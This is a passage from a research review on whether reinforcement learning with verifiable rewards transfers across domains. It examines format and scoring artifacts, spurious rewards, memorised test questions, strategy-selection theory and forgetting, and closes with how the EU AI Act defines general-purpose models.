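Suppose the model was only guessing, so that a quarter of its readable answers were correct both before and after training. Its scores would then imply that the program could read 43% of its answers before training and 78% after, and that increase alone could produce the whole gain. The copy trained on puzzles about liars also finished below 25%, at 21.5%. The copies trained on the mixed puzzles and on science finished at 29.2% and 36.9%, so more readable guesses can't explain all of their gains.

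A model that has only been pretrained may ramble until it reaches the length limit, or state its choice outside the part of the response that the grading program checks. RLVR on almost any subject can correct both faults, but so can a few worked examples in the prompt, without further training. With five examples, the larger Qwen3-14B-Base scored 39.9% on GPQA in tests by its developer, Qwen (2025).

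The scores alone can't prove that format caused a gain, so someone has to rescore the saved answers. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, did this for models trained on mathematics and their base models. In one example, both models correctly choose option B in a question about average speed, but the base model answers in a sentence and the trained model puts the letter in a box. A program that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the gain was 30.6 points when scored by such a program. It was 9.8 points when the same answers were scored by Lyu's program, which accepts either form.

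Lyu combined results from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, three from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, on three multiple-choice tests. The average gain was 22.5 points when the answers were scored with programs copied from public code, but 4.0 points with Lyu's own program. Answer format therefore accounted for 82% of the larger gain. This share was 77% when language models instead judged a sample of the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

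Format accounted for almost none of the gain in a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, because the base model already used the box when the prompt asked for it. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both base and trained models boxed nearly all their readable answers, so the position of the answer explains little of their gains in mathematics. Lyu also used some scoring programs on tests that the programs' developers don't use them for, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to published results. Still, a multiple-choice gain that starts from a score below chance needs a check for format effects before anyone calls it transfer.

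Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores reported in seven reinforcement learning papers with the models' official scores. They concluded that some of the reported gains came from testing the base models badly. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least improve scores more than putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

### Random and wrong rewards

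If a model already has an ability, it may not need correct rewards to start using it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards with little or no connection to correctness. (The first author of *DeepSeekMath* is a different Shao.) The gains, in percentage points, were:

| What earned the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
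| A common but wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Anything in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

In one model family, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the MATH-500 gain that correct rewards produced. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with random or wrong rewards, though correct rewards improved OLMo.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random or wrong rewards, around 90% or more of the answers contained code.

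Writing code more often can explain only part of the gain. Before training, the average score was 49.4% (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0). If the share of answers with code rose to 90% and nothing else changed, the score would be 57.6%, a gain of 8.2 points. Even if every answer contained code, the gain would be only 11.5 points, about half of what random rewards produced. The model must also have become more accurate on answers with code, answers without it, or both. More reliable use of the answer box is one possible reason, since rewarding the box alone added 13.8 points.

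The consistent effect of random rewards is surprising, because they should push good and bad answers up equally often. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a rise of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while one at 90% can reach 100%. The limit holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the effect. It argues instead that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

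### Leaked test questions

A model could also improve by recalling answers it saw in pretraining. In an experiment from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed the text of 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a benchmark of problems that the model had not seen in pretraining, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues similarly found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which contains questions written after their models' training data ended. Other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

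If Qwen had memorised so many problems, its low score before training needs an explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with random or wrong rewards switches the model to recalling memorised answers. The prompt may also have lowered the starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the base model did much worse on MATH-500 with Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message. Training could then recover points lost because of the template.

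Leaked questions can't explain every gain from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took two saved copies of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun to train it on more carefully selected text. They trained each copy 16 times on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the answers, the later copy gained an average of 4.5 points from 13.5%, and the earlier copy gained 0.6 points from 2.5%. The difference must come from what the two copies had already learned, since the answers and rewards were identical.

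Mao and colleagues emphasise the best runs, one of which took the later copy to 80.0%. But picking the best of 16 runs by test score uses information about correctness that the rewards left out. Their own definition of "reachability" (how far further training can take a model) uses the average over runs, so the average gain of 4.5 points is the fairer measure.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the dispute over random rewards as unresolved, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping. Old mathematics tests can overstate transfer from science. MATH500 is older than the Qwen models in the transfer tables, and GURU's experiments used Qwen2.5, the family with evidence of leaked questions. When science training raises such a model's MATH500 score by more than 20 points, some of the gain may come from recall. Newer tests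 and other model families give better evidence of transfer.

### Success in many attempts

If RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should find the same solutions given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and Qwen-based models on programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem on Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version.

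Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probabilities to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding correct solutions but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions could widen that range.

Lucky guesses complicate the comparison, because even on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that the base models mostly guessed.

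In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern of higher Pass@1 and lower Pass@1024 on most mathematics tests. On the planning task BoxNet, however, mathematics training raised Qwen's Pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's Pass@1024 also rose, although its accuracy on a single attempt fell. On the programming test CodeContests, Qwen's Pass@1024 rose or fell depending on whether the model was trained on mathematics alone or on both mathematics and code.

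A higher Pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model has a new ability. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to almost 100%. The original model could already solve the problem, but only rarely. Cheng and colleagues proved that training can raise or lower Pass@k just by changing how often a model uses each of its existing strategies.

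They also looked directly for new strategies by comparing 16 answers from the base Qwen model with 16 from the trained model on each of 240 questions. After training, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's answers to the same question. On one programming problem, the base model always compared positions in the text pair by pair, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of 16 answers. But a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, so some of these strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new.

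### From logic puzzles to mathematics

Training on a different subject makes it easier to rule out practice with the test material. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model only on four kinds of grid puzzle and tested it on hard mathematics. SFT came first, on puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model, because the original model could hardly solve any puzzles. They then trained one copy with ordinary reinforcement learning. Another copy received a bonus for correct solutions that the model after SFT would have been unlikely to write. The scores, in per cent, were:

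| Test | Original model | After SFT | Then ordinary RL | Then RL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| OlymMATH-Hard, 32 attempts | 16.0 | 23.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 9.4 | 27.0 | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| AIME 2025, 32 attempts | 34.0 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 76.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement on AIME, adding 17.6 points to the single-attempt score. Ordinary reinforcement learning added another 2.6. It had a much larger effect on the puzzles, where it raised the score on one type, Bridges, from 28.0% to 79.5%.

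The puzzle solutions contained no mathematics problems, but they came from a stronger reasoning model, so the OLMo model could also have learned that model's way of working. SFT raised the average number of distinct reasoning steps, such as planning, calculating or checking, in its answers to OlymMATH-Hard from 2.8 to 19.6. Imitating the stronger model's solutions to chemistry problems might have had a similar effect, so the experiment doesn't show whether logic puzzles have any special value.

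Maniparambil and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning made more problems solvable, because the share of OlymMATH-Hard problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 23% to 29%. The set has 100 problems, so this is a net gain of six. A model that solves a problem once in 32 attempts on average will fail all 32 attempts about 36% of the time. Some of the six could therefore be luck, and the model might have solved others before reinforcement learning if given more attempts.

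Ordinary reinforcement learning also made the model's runs of calculating and checking about twice as long, while tentative guesses fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The bonus restored much of the lost exploration, and the share of problems solved in 32 attempts rose to 36%. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute this gain to the model's restored ability to change course. But on the 16 problems that only the model with the bonus solved, the patterns they associate with recovering from a wrong turn appeared in 3 of 24 correct solutions. They also reported results for the saved copy of this model that did best at mathematics, which may make the gain look larger than it is.

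### Shortcuts built from known steps

With an ordinary language model, nobody can be sure that a strategy was missing from the pretraining text. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules they knew completely.

In this language, the model rewrites strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". To reduce "bae" to a single letter, the model applies the first rule to get "bc" and the second to get "a". Pretraining contained only individual steps like these. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing longer strings to the right letter. Its answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

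Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. Afterwards, it solved problems at these levels with 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps into shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every rewrite against the rules and found that the model mostly used individual steps at first. Valid shortcuts became more common than these only after about 12,500 rounds of training. By the end, most of the model's combined steps reused shortcuts from earlier in training.

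A model trained by SFT on its own correct answers improved faster at first but then stopped improving. It also tried many shortcuts, a large share of which broke the rules. SFT trains the model to copy every step in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also makes steps less likely when they are more common in failed answers than in successful ones, so it filters out more of these mistakes.

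What the model could learn from reinforcement learning still depended on pretraining. When the pretraining text contained few chains of one reduction after another, the model didn't reliably learn to compress these steps into shortcuts. Adding more reductions without connecting them into chains didn't help.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, using simplification of logic circuits. SFT first taught the model to remove one component at a time. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four levels that were too long for this method. Before GRPO, the model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts per circuit. The trained model also used a shortcut that its training had never required. In 7 of 9 circuits, it correctly replaced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which works because the part in brackets is always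 false.

These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can build complete strategies that the starting model practically never produces. But the strategies consist of known steps, and the problems were hard mainly because of the length limit, so the original models might have solved them slowly with a higher limit. The new shortcut was also closely related to the shortcuts in training, so the experiment doesn't show that a strategy learned in chemistry would carry over to law.

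### What elicitation means in practice

Reinforcement learning can make a model more useful even if it only makes the model use an existing ability more reliably. Someone who asks for one plan benefits from Qwen's higher single-attempt accuracy on BoxNet, even if the original model could eventually have found the same plans. A model that gets the right answer once in 50 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right.

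The value is different for someone who can check answers automatically. A programmer with a good set of tests, or a mathematician with a proof checker, can have the model make hundreds of attempts and keep one that works. A narrower range of solutions is a loss for them, so the base model may be the better choice on some problems.

How useful a higher score is in practice depends on where it comes from. If the model has only learned to put its answer in a box, that doesn't help a person, who can read the answer in a sentence just as easily, though it may help a program that needs the answer in a fixed place. Finishing an answer before the length limit helps both the person and the program. If the model is recalling leaked test answers, the higher score doesn't mean it will be more useful on new problems.

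Eliciting an ability the model already had counts as improvement when the model gives more useful answers to new questions. But it weakens the claim that science problems were necessary, because training on puzzles or putting a few examples in the prompt might have drawn out the same ability.

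## Explanations of why training in one domain helps or harms another

When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, Qwen got better at planning and worse at using software tools, and Gemma did the reverse. The training included no planning or tool use, so it must have changed something that those tasks share with mathematics. One theory is meant to explain both the gains and the losses, but most other work explains only why reinforcement learning does less harm than supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

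### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

The theory comes from the same paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, which appeared in October 2026. Cheng and colleagues treat a solution as two steps. The model first picks a strategy, such as algebra or a search through every case, and then carries it out:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Here x is the problem, z the strategy, y the answer and π the model's probability. Rewards depend on the answer, but they make the model more likely to choose strategies that lead to correct answers and better at carrying them out.

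The change spreads because the model has no separate list of preferences for each problem. It represents a problem as a long list of numbers, called features, and computes its preferences from them. If training makes algebra more likely on one problem, algebra also becomes more likely on problems with similar features, whether or not it works there. The theory measures similarity as

overlap = φ(x′)·φ(x) / φ(x)·φ(x)

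where φ(x) stands for the features of a training problem and φ(x′) for those of a new one. The overlap is 1 if the features are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If it is negative, training pushes the preferences on the new problem the other way.

To find which strategies training favours on a new problem, take each strategy in turn and add up the overlaps of all the training problems on which it works. The favoured strategies are those with the highest total. Cheng and colleagues proved that, in the limit of long training, the model picks only among these and keeps its original preferences between them. The chance that it picks a strategy that works on the new problem is then

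P(valid) = π₀(favoured and valid) / π₀(favoured)

where π₀ is the weight that the base model gave to those strategies on the new problem.

### A worked example

Suppose the base model approaches a new problem by enumeration (listing every case) with probability 0.2, by algebra with probability 0.3 and by recalling facts with probability 0.5. Training favours the first two, perhaps because both solve every training problem and recall solves none. Their combined weight is 0.5, so after training the model picks enumeration with probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and algebra with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. It never relies on recall. Whether this helps depends on what the new problem needs:

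| Strategies that work on the new problem | Chance of picking one before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Enumeration or algebra | 0.5 | 1 |
| Enumeration or recall | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0 |

The same training doubles the model's chance of solving a problem that needs algebra and reduces it to zero on one that needs recall. If the model does algebra correctly half the time, its accuracy on the algebra problem rises from 15% to 30%.

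The effect of training also depends on the base model. If another model started with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the same training would raise its chance of picking algebra only from 0.7 to 0.78. It would lose little on recall problems because it seldom solved them before training. Cheng and colleagues attribute the contrast between Qwen and Gemma to differences in starting preferences and overlaps.

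Real training stops well before the limit, and Cheng and colleagues also derived a rule for that case. Suppose the base model starts with the same three weights on a single training problem, and training raises the combined chance of enumeration and algebra there from 0.5 to 0.9. The odds in favour of these strategies rise from 1 to 9. On a new problem, the odds are multiplied by 9 to the power of the overlap. With an overlap of 0.5, the odds triple, which raises the combined chance from 0.5 to 0.75.

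| Overlap with the training problem | Enumeration | Algebra | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Any positive overlap, in the limit | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

After a short training run, performance changes less on distant problems than on similar ones, which fits the usual finding that near transfer is larger than far transfer. But in this example, if training goes on long enough, the model completely loses recall on any related problem, however small the overlap.

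### Which assumptions are realistic

It is reasonable to assume that a model is more likely to use some methods than others and that rewards change these likelihoods. Several of the other assumptions are much less realistic.

The theory assumes that the model picks one strategy from a fixed list before it starts, but reasoning models often try one method and switch to another when the first isn't working. The theory also assumes that the features are fixed, so training can change how the model responds to a problem but not how it represents the problem. Actual training adjusts parameters throughout the model, including those that produce the features.

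The proof also requires that the training problems not overlap. Cheng and colleagues assume this for clarity and say the analysis extends to problems whose features are linearly independent, meaning that no problem's features are a weighted sum of the others'. A collection of 48,000 mathematics problems probably contains many near-duplicates, so even this weaker condition is doubtful.

The accuracy figures in the worked example also depend on the assumption that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new problem. This is probably wrong for closely related subjects. For example, Prabhudesai and colleagues found fewer arithmetic mistakes after physics training, which would help with any problem that involves calculation.

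The limit is an idealisation. Two strategies both remain only if their totals are exactly equal, as they are when both solve the same training problems. A small difference would eliminate one of them. The formula also assumes a tiny but nonzero penalty for drifting from the base model. Without a penalty, the model ends up using only the working strategy it used most often at the start, which in the example would be algebra.

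The formula is therefore more useful for explaining how one kind of training can help on some problems and hurt on others than for predicting scores. Predicting a score would require knowing which strategies work on each question and how much that question overlaps with the training problems. Cheng and colleagues measured neither, and until someone does, researchers can fit the theory to almost any pattern of gains and losses after the fact.

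### Strategies in the models' solutions

Cheng and colleagues checked whether training changes the strategies a model uses by comparing the base Qwen model's answers with those of the model trained on mathematics. They used 240 questions from six tests: three in mathematics, two in programming and one in science. The language model GPT-5.6-Luna described the main strategy in each answer, then grouped the descriptions with no information about which model had written the answers or whether they were correct. A second model checked the descriptions and groups. Two answers counted as using the same strategy if they differed only in notation, mistakes, or whether the model worked by hand or in code.

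The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). It fell on all six tests, and fell most on the two programming tests, although the training included no programming problems. This is good evidence for one part of the theory, that a shift in preferences spreads beyond the training domain.

One programming problem is to find the smallest difference between two numbers in a list whose positions are at least a given distance apart. Eight of the base model's 16 answers kept a sorted list and searched it for the nearest values, six compared every pair, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's answers used the first method.

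The 12.7% of answers that used a strategy missing from the base model's samples are harder to explain. The theory doesn't allow for new strategies, so it implies that these were rare ones that training made common. On one programming question, the trained model used a fast search in 11 answers and the base model's slower pairwise comparison in five. If training had reached the theory's limit with both strategies surviving, the base model would have used them in about the same ratio, and it would almost never have used pairwise comparison in all 16 of its sampled answers, as it did. The trained model may have been partway through abandoning the slower method.

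The clearest example of a lost strategy comes from a model trained on both mathematics and programming. On one problem, the task was to sum the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. The trained model never solved it, and all of its programs ran out of time. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the base model never succeeded and the trained model succeeded 74 times. Cheng and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't test it.

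A trained model can also lose points without changing its strategy. One tool-use task is to get five facts about axolotls. The base model writes a single correct request to the tool and stops. The trained model writes the same request, then asks for the tool's output, makes up further exchanges and repeats the request, so the scoring program marks it wrong. Its approach was right but it didn't stop, which looks more like a formatting fault.

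### Why imitation changes a model more

The theory also suggests why SFT usually does more damage. Reinforcement learning rewards every strategy that reaches the right answer, while SFT reinforces only those that appear in the written solutions. If every written solution in the example uses enumeration, SFT lowers the chance of picking algebra from 0.3 to 0, whereas reinforcement learning would have raised it to 0.6.

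SFT does more harm when the model being trained approaches problems differently from the model that wrote the solutions. Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma and a smaller Qwen model on solutions from Qwen3-32B, and Gemma's performance suffered more. They suggest that the smaller Qwen model already preferred strategies similar to those in the solutions, though they didn't measure this.

A standard way to measure how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

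KL = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of option i after training and qᵢ its probability before. If the base model has the same three weights on a training problem, reinforcement learning changes them from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. SFT on enumeration changes them to 1, 0 and 0, a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61. Both models now always pick a strategy that works on the training problem, but SFT has moved its model more than twice as far.

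Many versions of a model could solve a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that, in general, reinforcement learning tends towards the version closest to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can end up arbitrarily far from it. In experiments with language models and robot-control models, they found that the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, determined how much the model forgot of its earlier tasks.

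In the worked example, the chance of success doubles on one problem and falls to zero on another, though the divergence is 0.69 in both cases. Divergence may therefore predict average forgetting over many tasks without predicting which abilities a model will lose.

### How far the mathematics-trained models moved

Huan and colleagues measured how far training on mathematics had moved their models from the base model. On MATH500 problems, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 for the reinforcement-learning model and 0.372 for the SFT model that had imitated short solutions. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. For scale, changing the probabilities of two tokens from 50/50 to 60/40 gives a divergence of 0.020, and changing them to 90/10 gives 0.368.

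They also checked where each token that a trained model wrote ranked among the base model's possible next tokens. On average, the reinforcement-learning model's tokens ranked 0.98 places lower in the base model's ranking, compared with 10.6 places lower for the same SFT model's tokens.

In one test, the models had to write a resignation email to a boss. Reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of only 14 tokens in its model's response, including "formally" and the brackets that the instructions required. SFT had changed 158, many of them words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical solution. Part of the difference may come from a longer response, but the words suggest that the SFT model applied a way of reasoning learned from mathematics to a task that didn't need it.

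To measure changes inside the models, Huan and colleagues recorded the numbers that each layer produced while processing a question. They reduced these to two main directions of variation and measured how far the average position had moved. The units have no everyday meaning, so only the comparisons matter:

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
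| SFT, long solutions | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT, short solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

Reinforcement learning caused the least movement in every column. But on the non-reasoning tasks, it moved the model almost as far as SFT on long solutions did, even though the reinforcement-learning model scored 70.0% on IFEval and the SFT model scored 42.3%. Internal movement, at least on this measure, therefore predicts forgetting poorly.

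A model that changes less also has less room to improve. The reinforcement-learning model's output on IFEval hardly changed, and its score there rose by less than a point. Measurements like these can help explain why a model kept an ability, but they are no reason to expect a gain in a new subject.

### Learning from its own answers

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in several ways that could each reduce forgetting. The model learns from text it has just written, and from wrong answers as well as right ones. Many versions of the method also penalise drift from the base model.

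*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge, or arithmetic puzzles. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and refusing harmful requests. SFT on a larger model's answers caused more forgetting than GRPO did.

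Forgetting depended on whether the model learned from its own current answers. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused substantially less forgetting. Removing the drift penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. The way GRPO computes advantages also didn't explain why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting.

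This agrees with the later finding by Huan and colleagues that on-policy training is the most important factor in transfer from mathematics. Lambert describes a related test from *RL's Razor*, in which using on-policy data accounted for the whole difference between the methods, and lowering the probability of wrong answers had no detectable effect.

One weakness of the original comparison by Huan and colleagues is that it used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues tried SFT at two learning rates. At the lower rate, the model forgot less but also learned less of the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. A lower SFT learning rate in the original comparison might therefore have preserved more of the model's other abilities but improved its mathematics less.

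Chen and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training on a model's own answers helps it retain old knowledge. They represent the model's behaviour as a bell curve that initially covers its old knowledge and lies some distance from a new task. With only one curve, imitation preserves slightly more old knowledge than reinforcement learning because it stretches the curve to cover both places. With two curves, one for old knowledge and one free to move, the result reverses. Imitation draws probability away from the old curve, which reduces overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning moves the free curve to the new task and leaves the old one almost intact. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are more like the second case because they can already do many different things.

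The phrasing of training answers may also matter. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which several outputs have the same meaning, as "B" and "option B" might. SFT on correct answers teaches the model what to answer and how to phrase it, and learning the phrasing can shift its decisions on earlier tasks. In the idealised case, reinforcement learning rewards every correct phrasing equally, so it doesn't push the model towards a particular one. The proof covers a model that outputs a single token, which is far simpler than one that writes a long solution.

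On-policy training can still cause forgetting, as when Qwen became worse at following instructions and refusing harmful requests. SFT isn't always harmful. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that scores outside the training domain can recover during longer training, and that the result also depends on data quality and the base model's ability. If a model keeps moving away from its starting point while those scores recover, distance alone can't explain what it forgets.

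### Five separate skills

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, looked for an explanation in the skills that make up reasoning. They built a test of five skills:

- **Calculation:** carrying out arithmetic or algebra
- **Enumeration:** listing every case that meets some conditions
- **Simulation:** following a process step by step, such as an object cooling
- **Fact retrieval:** recalling a theorem, law or definition
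- **Diagnosis:** finding and correcting an error in a solution

The questions cover mathematics, physics, programming and general tasks such as writing, with 50 to 200 questions for each combination of skill and subject. Bai and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter models that Huan and colleagues had released, and trained smaller ones with the same method. All of these models were trained only on mathematics, so physics was outside their training domain.

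Reinforcement learning produced fairly even results across the five skills in both mathematics and physics, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced uneven ones. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT model scored about three times as high as its base model on mathematical diagnosis but lower than the base model on enumeration and simulation. Both methods transferred only weakly to tasks outside reasoning.

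The high diagnosis score may partly reflect style, because a model earned credit only if it answered correctly and explicitly said it was checking its work. The SFT models had imitated a teacher, and long solutions from such teachers are full of phrases such as "wait". Bai and colleagues also report that SFT left the 14-billion-parameter model below its base model on calculation, which is hard to reconcile with the two SFT versions' gains of 17 and 25 points on MATH500. They show most results as charts of each model's profile, and a model with an even profile isn't necessarily strong.

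The physics results from the smallest model are more informative about transfer. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, this 1.7-billion-parameter model improved at all five physics skills. Its calculation score was the highest throughout, but fact retrieval improved too. The model is unlikely to have learned much physics from mathematics problems, so it probably got better at using laws it had learned earlier.

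Bai and colleagues also report that about 98% of the parameters changed in the reinforcement-learning model and in both SFT models, and that the total size of the changes was within 2% across the three. They conclude that the training objective, not the amount of change, explains the difference in behaviour. If so, the distance between models' parameters is a poor substitute for the distance between their outputs, since Huan and colleagues found large differences in the outputs of the same models. But such similar totals are surprising when SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher, and the listed number of changed parameters, 1.44 billion, is only about a tenth of the model, which doesn't match the reported 98%. The measurement should be repeated before it is given much weight.

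### Predictions for a chemistry-trained model

No one has tested these accounts on a model trained only on chemistry, but they lead to different expectations.

According to the strategy-selection theory, the result depends on which chemistry problems the model practises. Guessing and checking works well on problems that ask for a molecule with a given formula, so training on them should make the model use that method more often on problems it represents similarly, perhaps including scheduling problems and logic puzzles. Reaction prediction depends more on remembering similar reactions, so training on it should make the model rely more on recall. The first kind of training might help with planning and hurt on legal questions that depend on remembering a rule, while the second might do the opposite. Checking and backtracking grew unevenly in ether0, which fits this theory, but this evidence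 comes only from chemistry.

The distance account predicts more forgetting from chemistry than from mathematics, even under reinforcement learning. If the base model solves a problem with probability r, a trained model that always solves it must have a KL divergence of at least −ln r from the base model. That minimum is 0.69 for a problem the base model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 1% of the time. Chemistry models often start with tasks they can hardly do, and even DeepSeek R1 almost always failed at many of ether0's tasks. A model that learns such tasks has to end up far from its base model, which fits ether0's loss of conversational ability, although its developers measured neither the distance nor the size of the loss.

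The studies of on-policy training suggest that the most likely source of damage is the imitation stage that most chemistry models go through first. Training a model on its own solutions may still cause harm if those solutions are out of date. For example, ether0 was trained to imitate saved solutions, most of them from specialised copies of the same model. Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that fresh answers from the model itself would have done less damage.

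If the skill-level results carry over to chemistry, reinforcement learning on chemistry problems should improve several skills at once and help most with nearby sciences, with little effect on writing or conversation. This is the weakest of the predictions, because Bai and colleagues studied only mathematics training, and chemistry problems may use the five skills in very different proportions.

The accounts differ most about a model that can already solve many of its chemistry problems and trains on them by reinforcement learning alone. Such a model needs to move only a short distance, so the distance account predicts little forgetting. Under the strategy-selection theory, the model could completely lose a useful method on some questions while improving on others. These gains and losses could cancel out in a benchmark average, so researchers would have to compare the model before and after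 training, question by question, and examine how it reached its answers.

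## Whether a scientific label tells a regulator what a model can do

Some proposals to halt training of the most powerful AI models would let work on narrow or scientific systems continue, so that people could still benefit from advances in medicine or materials. A regulator who exempts a model because it was trained on science is relying on a label, since developers of such models have published hardly any scores in law, medicine or planning. A rule can instead be based on the training data, the computing power or the measured abilities of the finished model, and most existing regulatory texts combine several of these.

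### How existing texts draw the line

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties, but it doesn't halt any training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the Act's definition, which is based on capability: a general-purpose model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. This exclusion applies to every subject, not only science, and ends at release.

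The Commission considered it impossible to list the tasks a general-purpose model must perform, so it adopted a simpler indicator. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission calls computing power "an imperfect proxy", so a model above the threshold may not count and one below it may. A model that only simulates weather or physical systems isn't general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that only transcribes speech isn't either, although it produces text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

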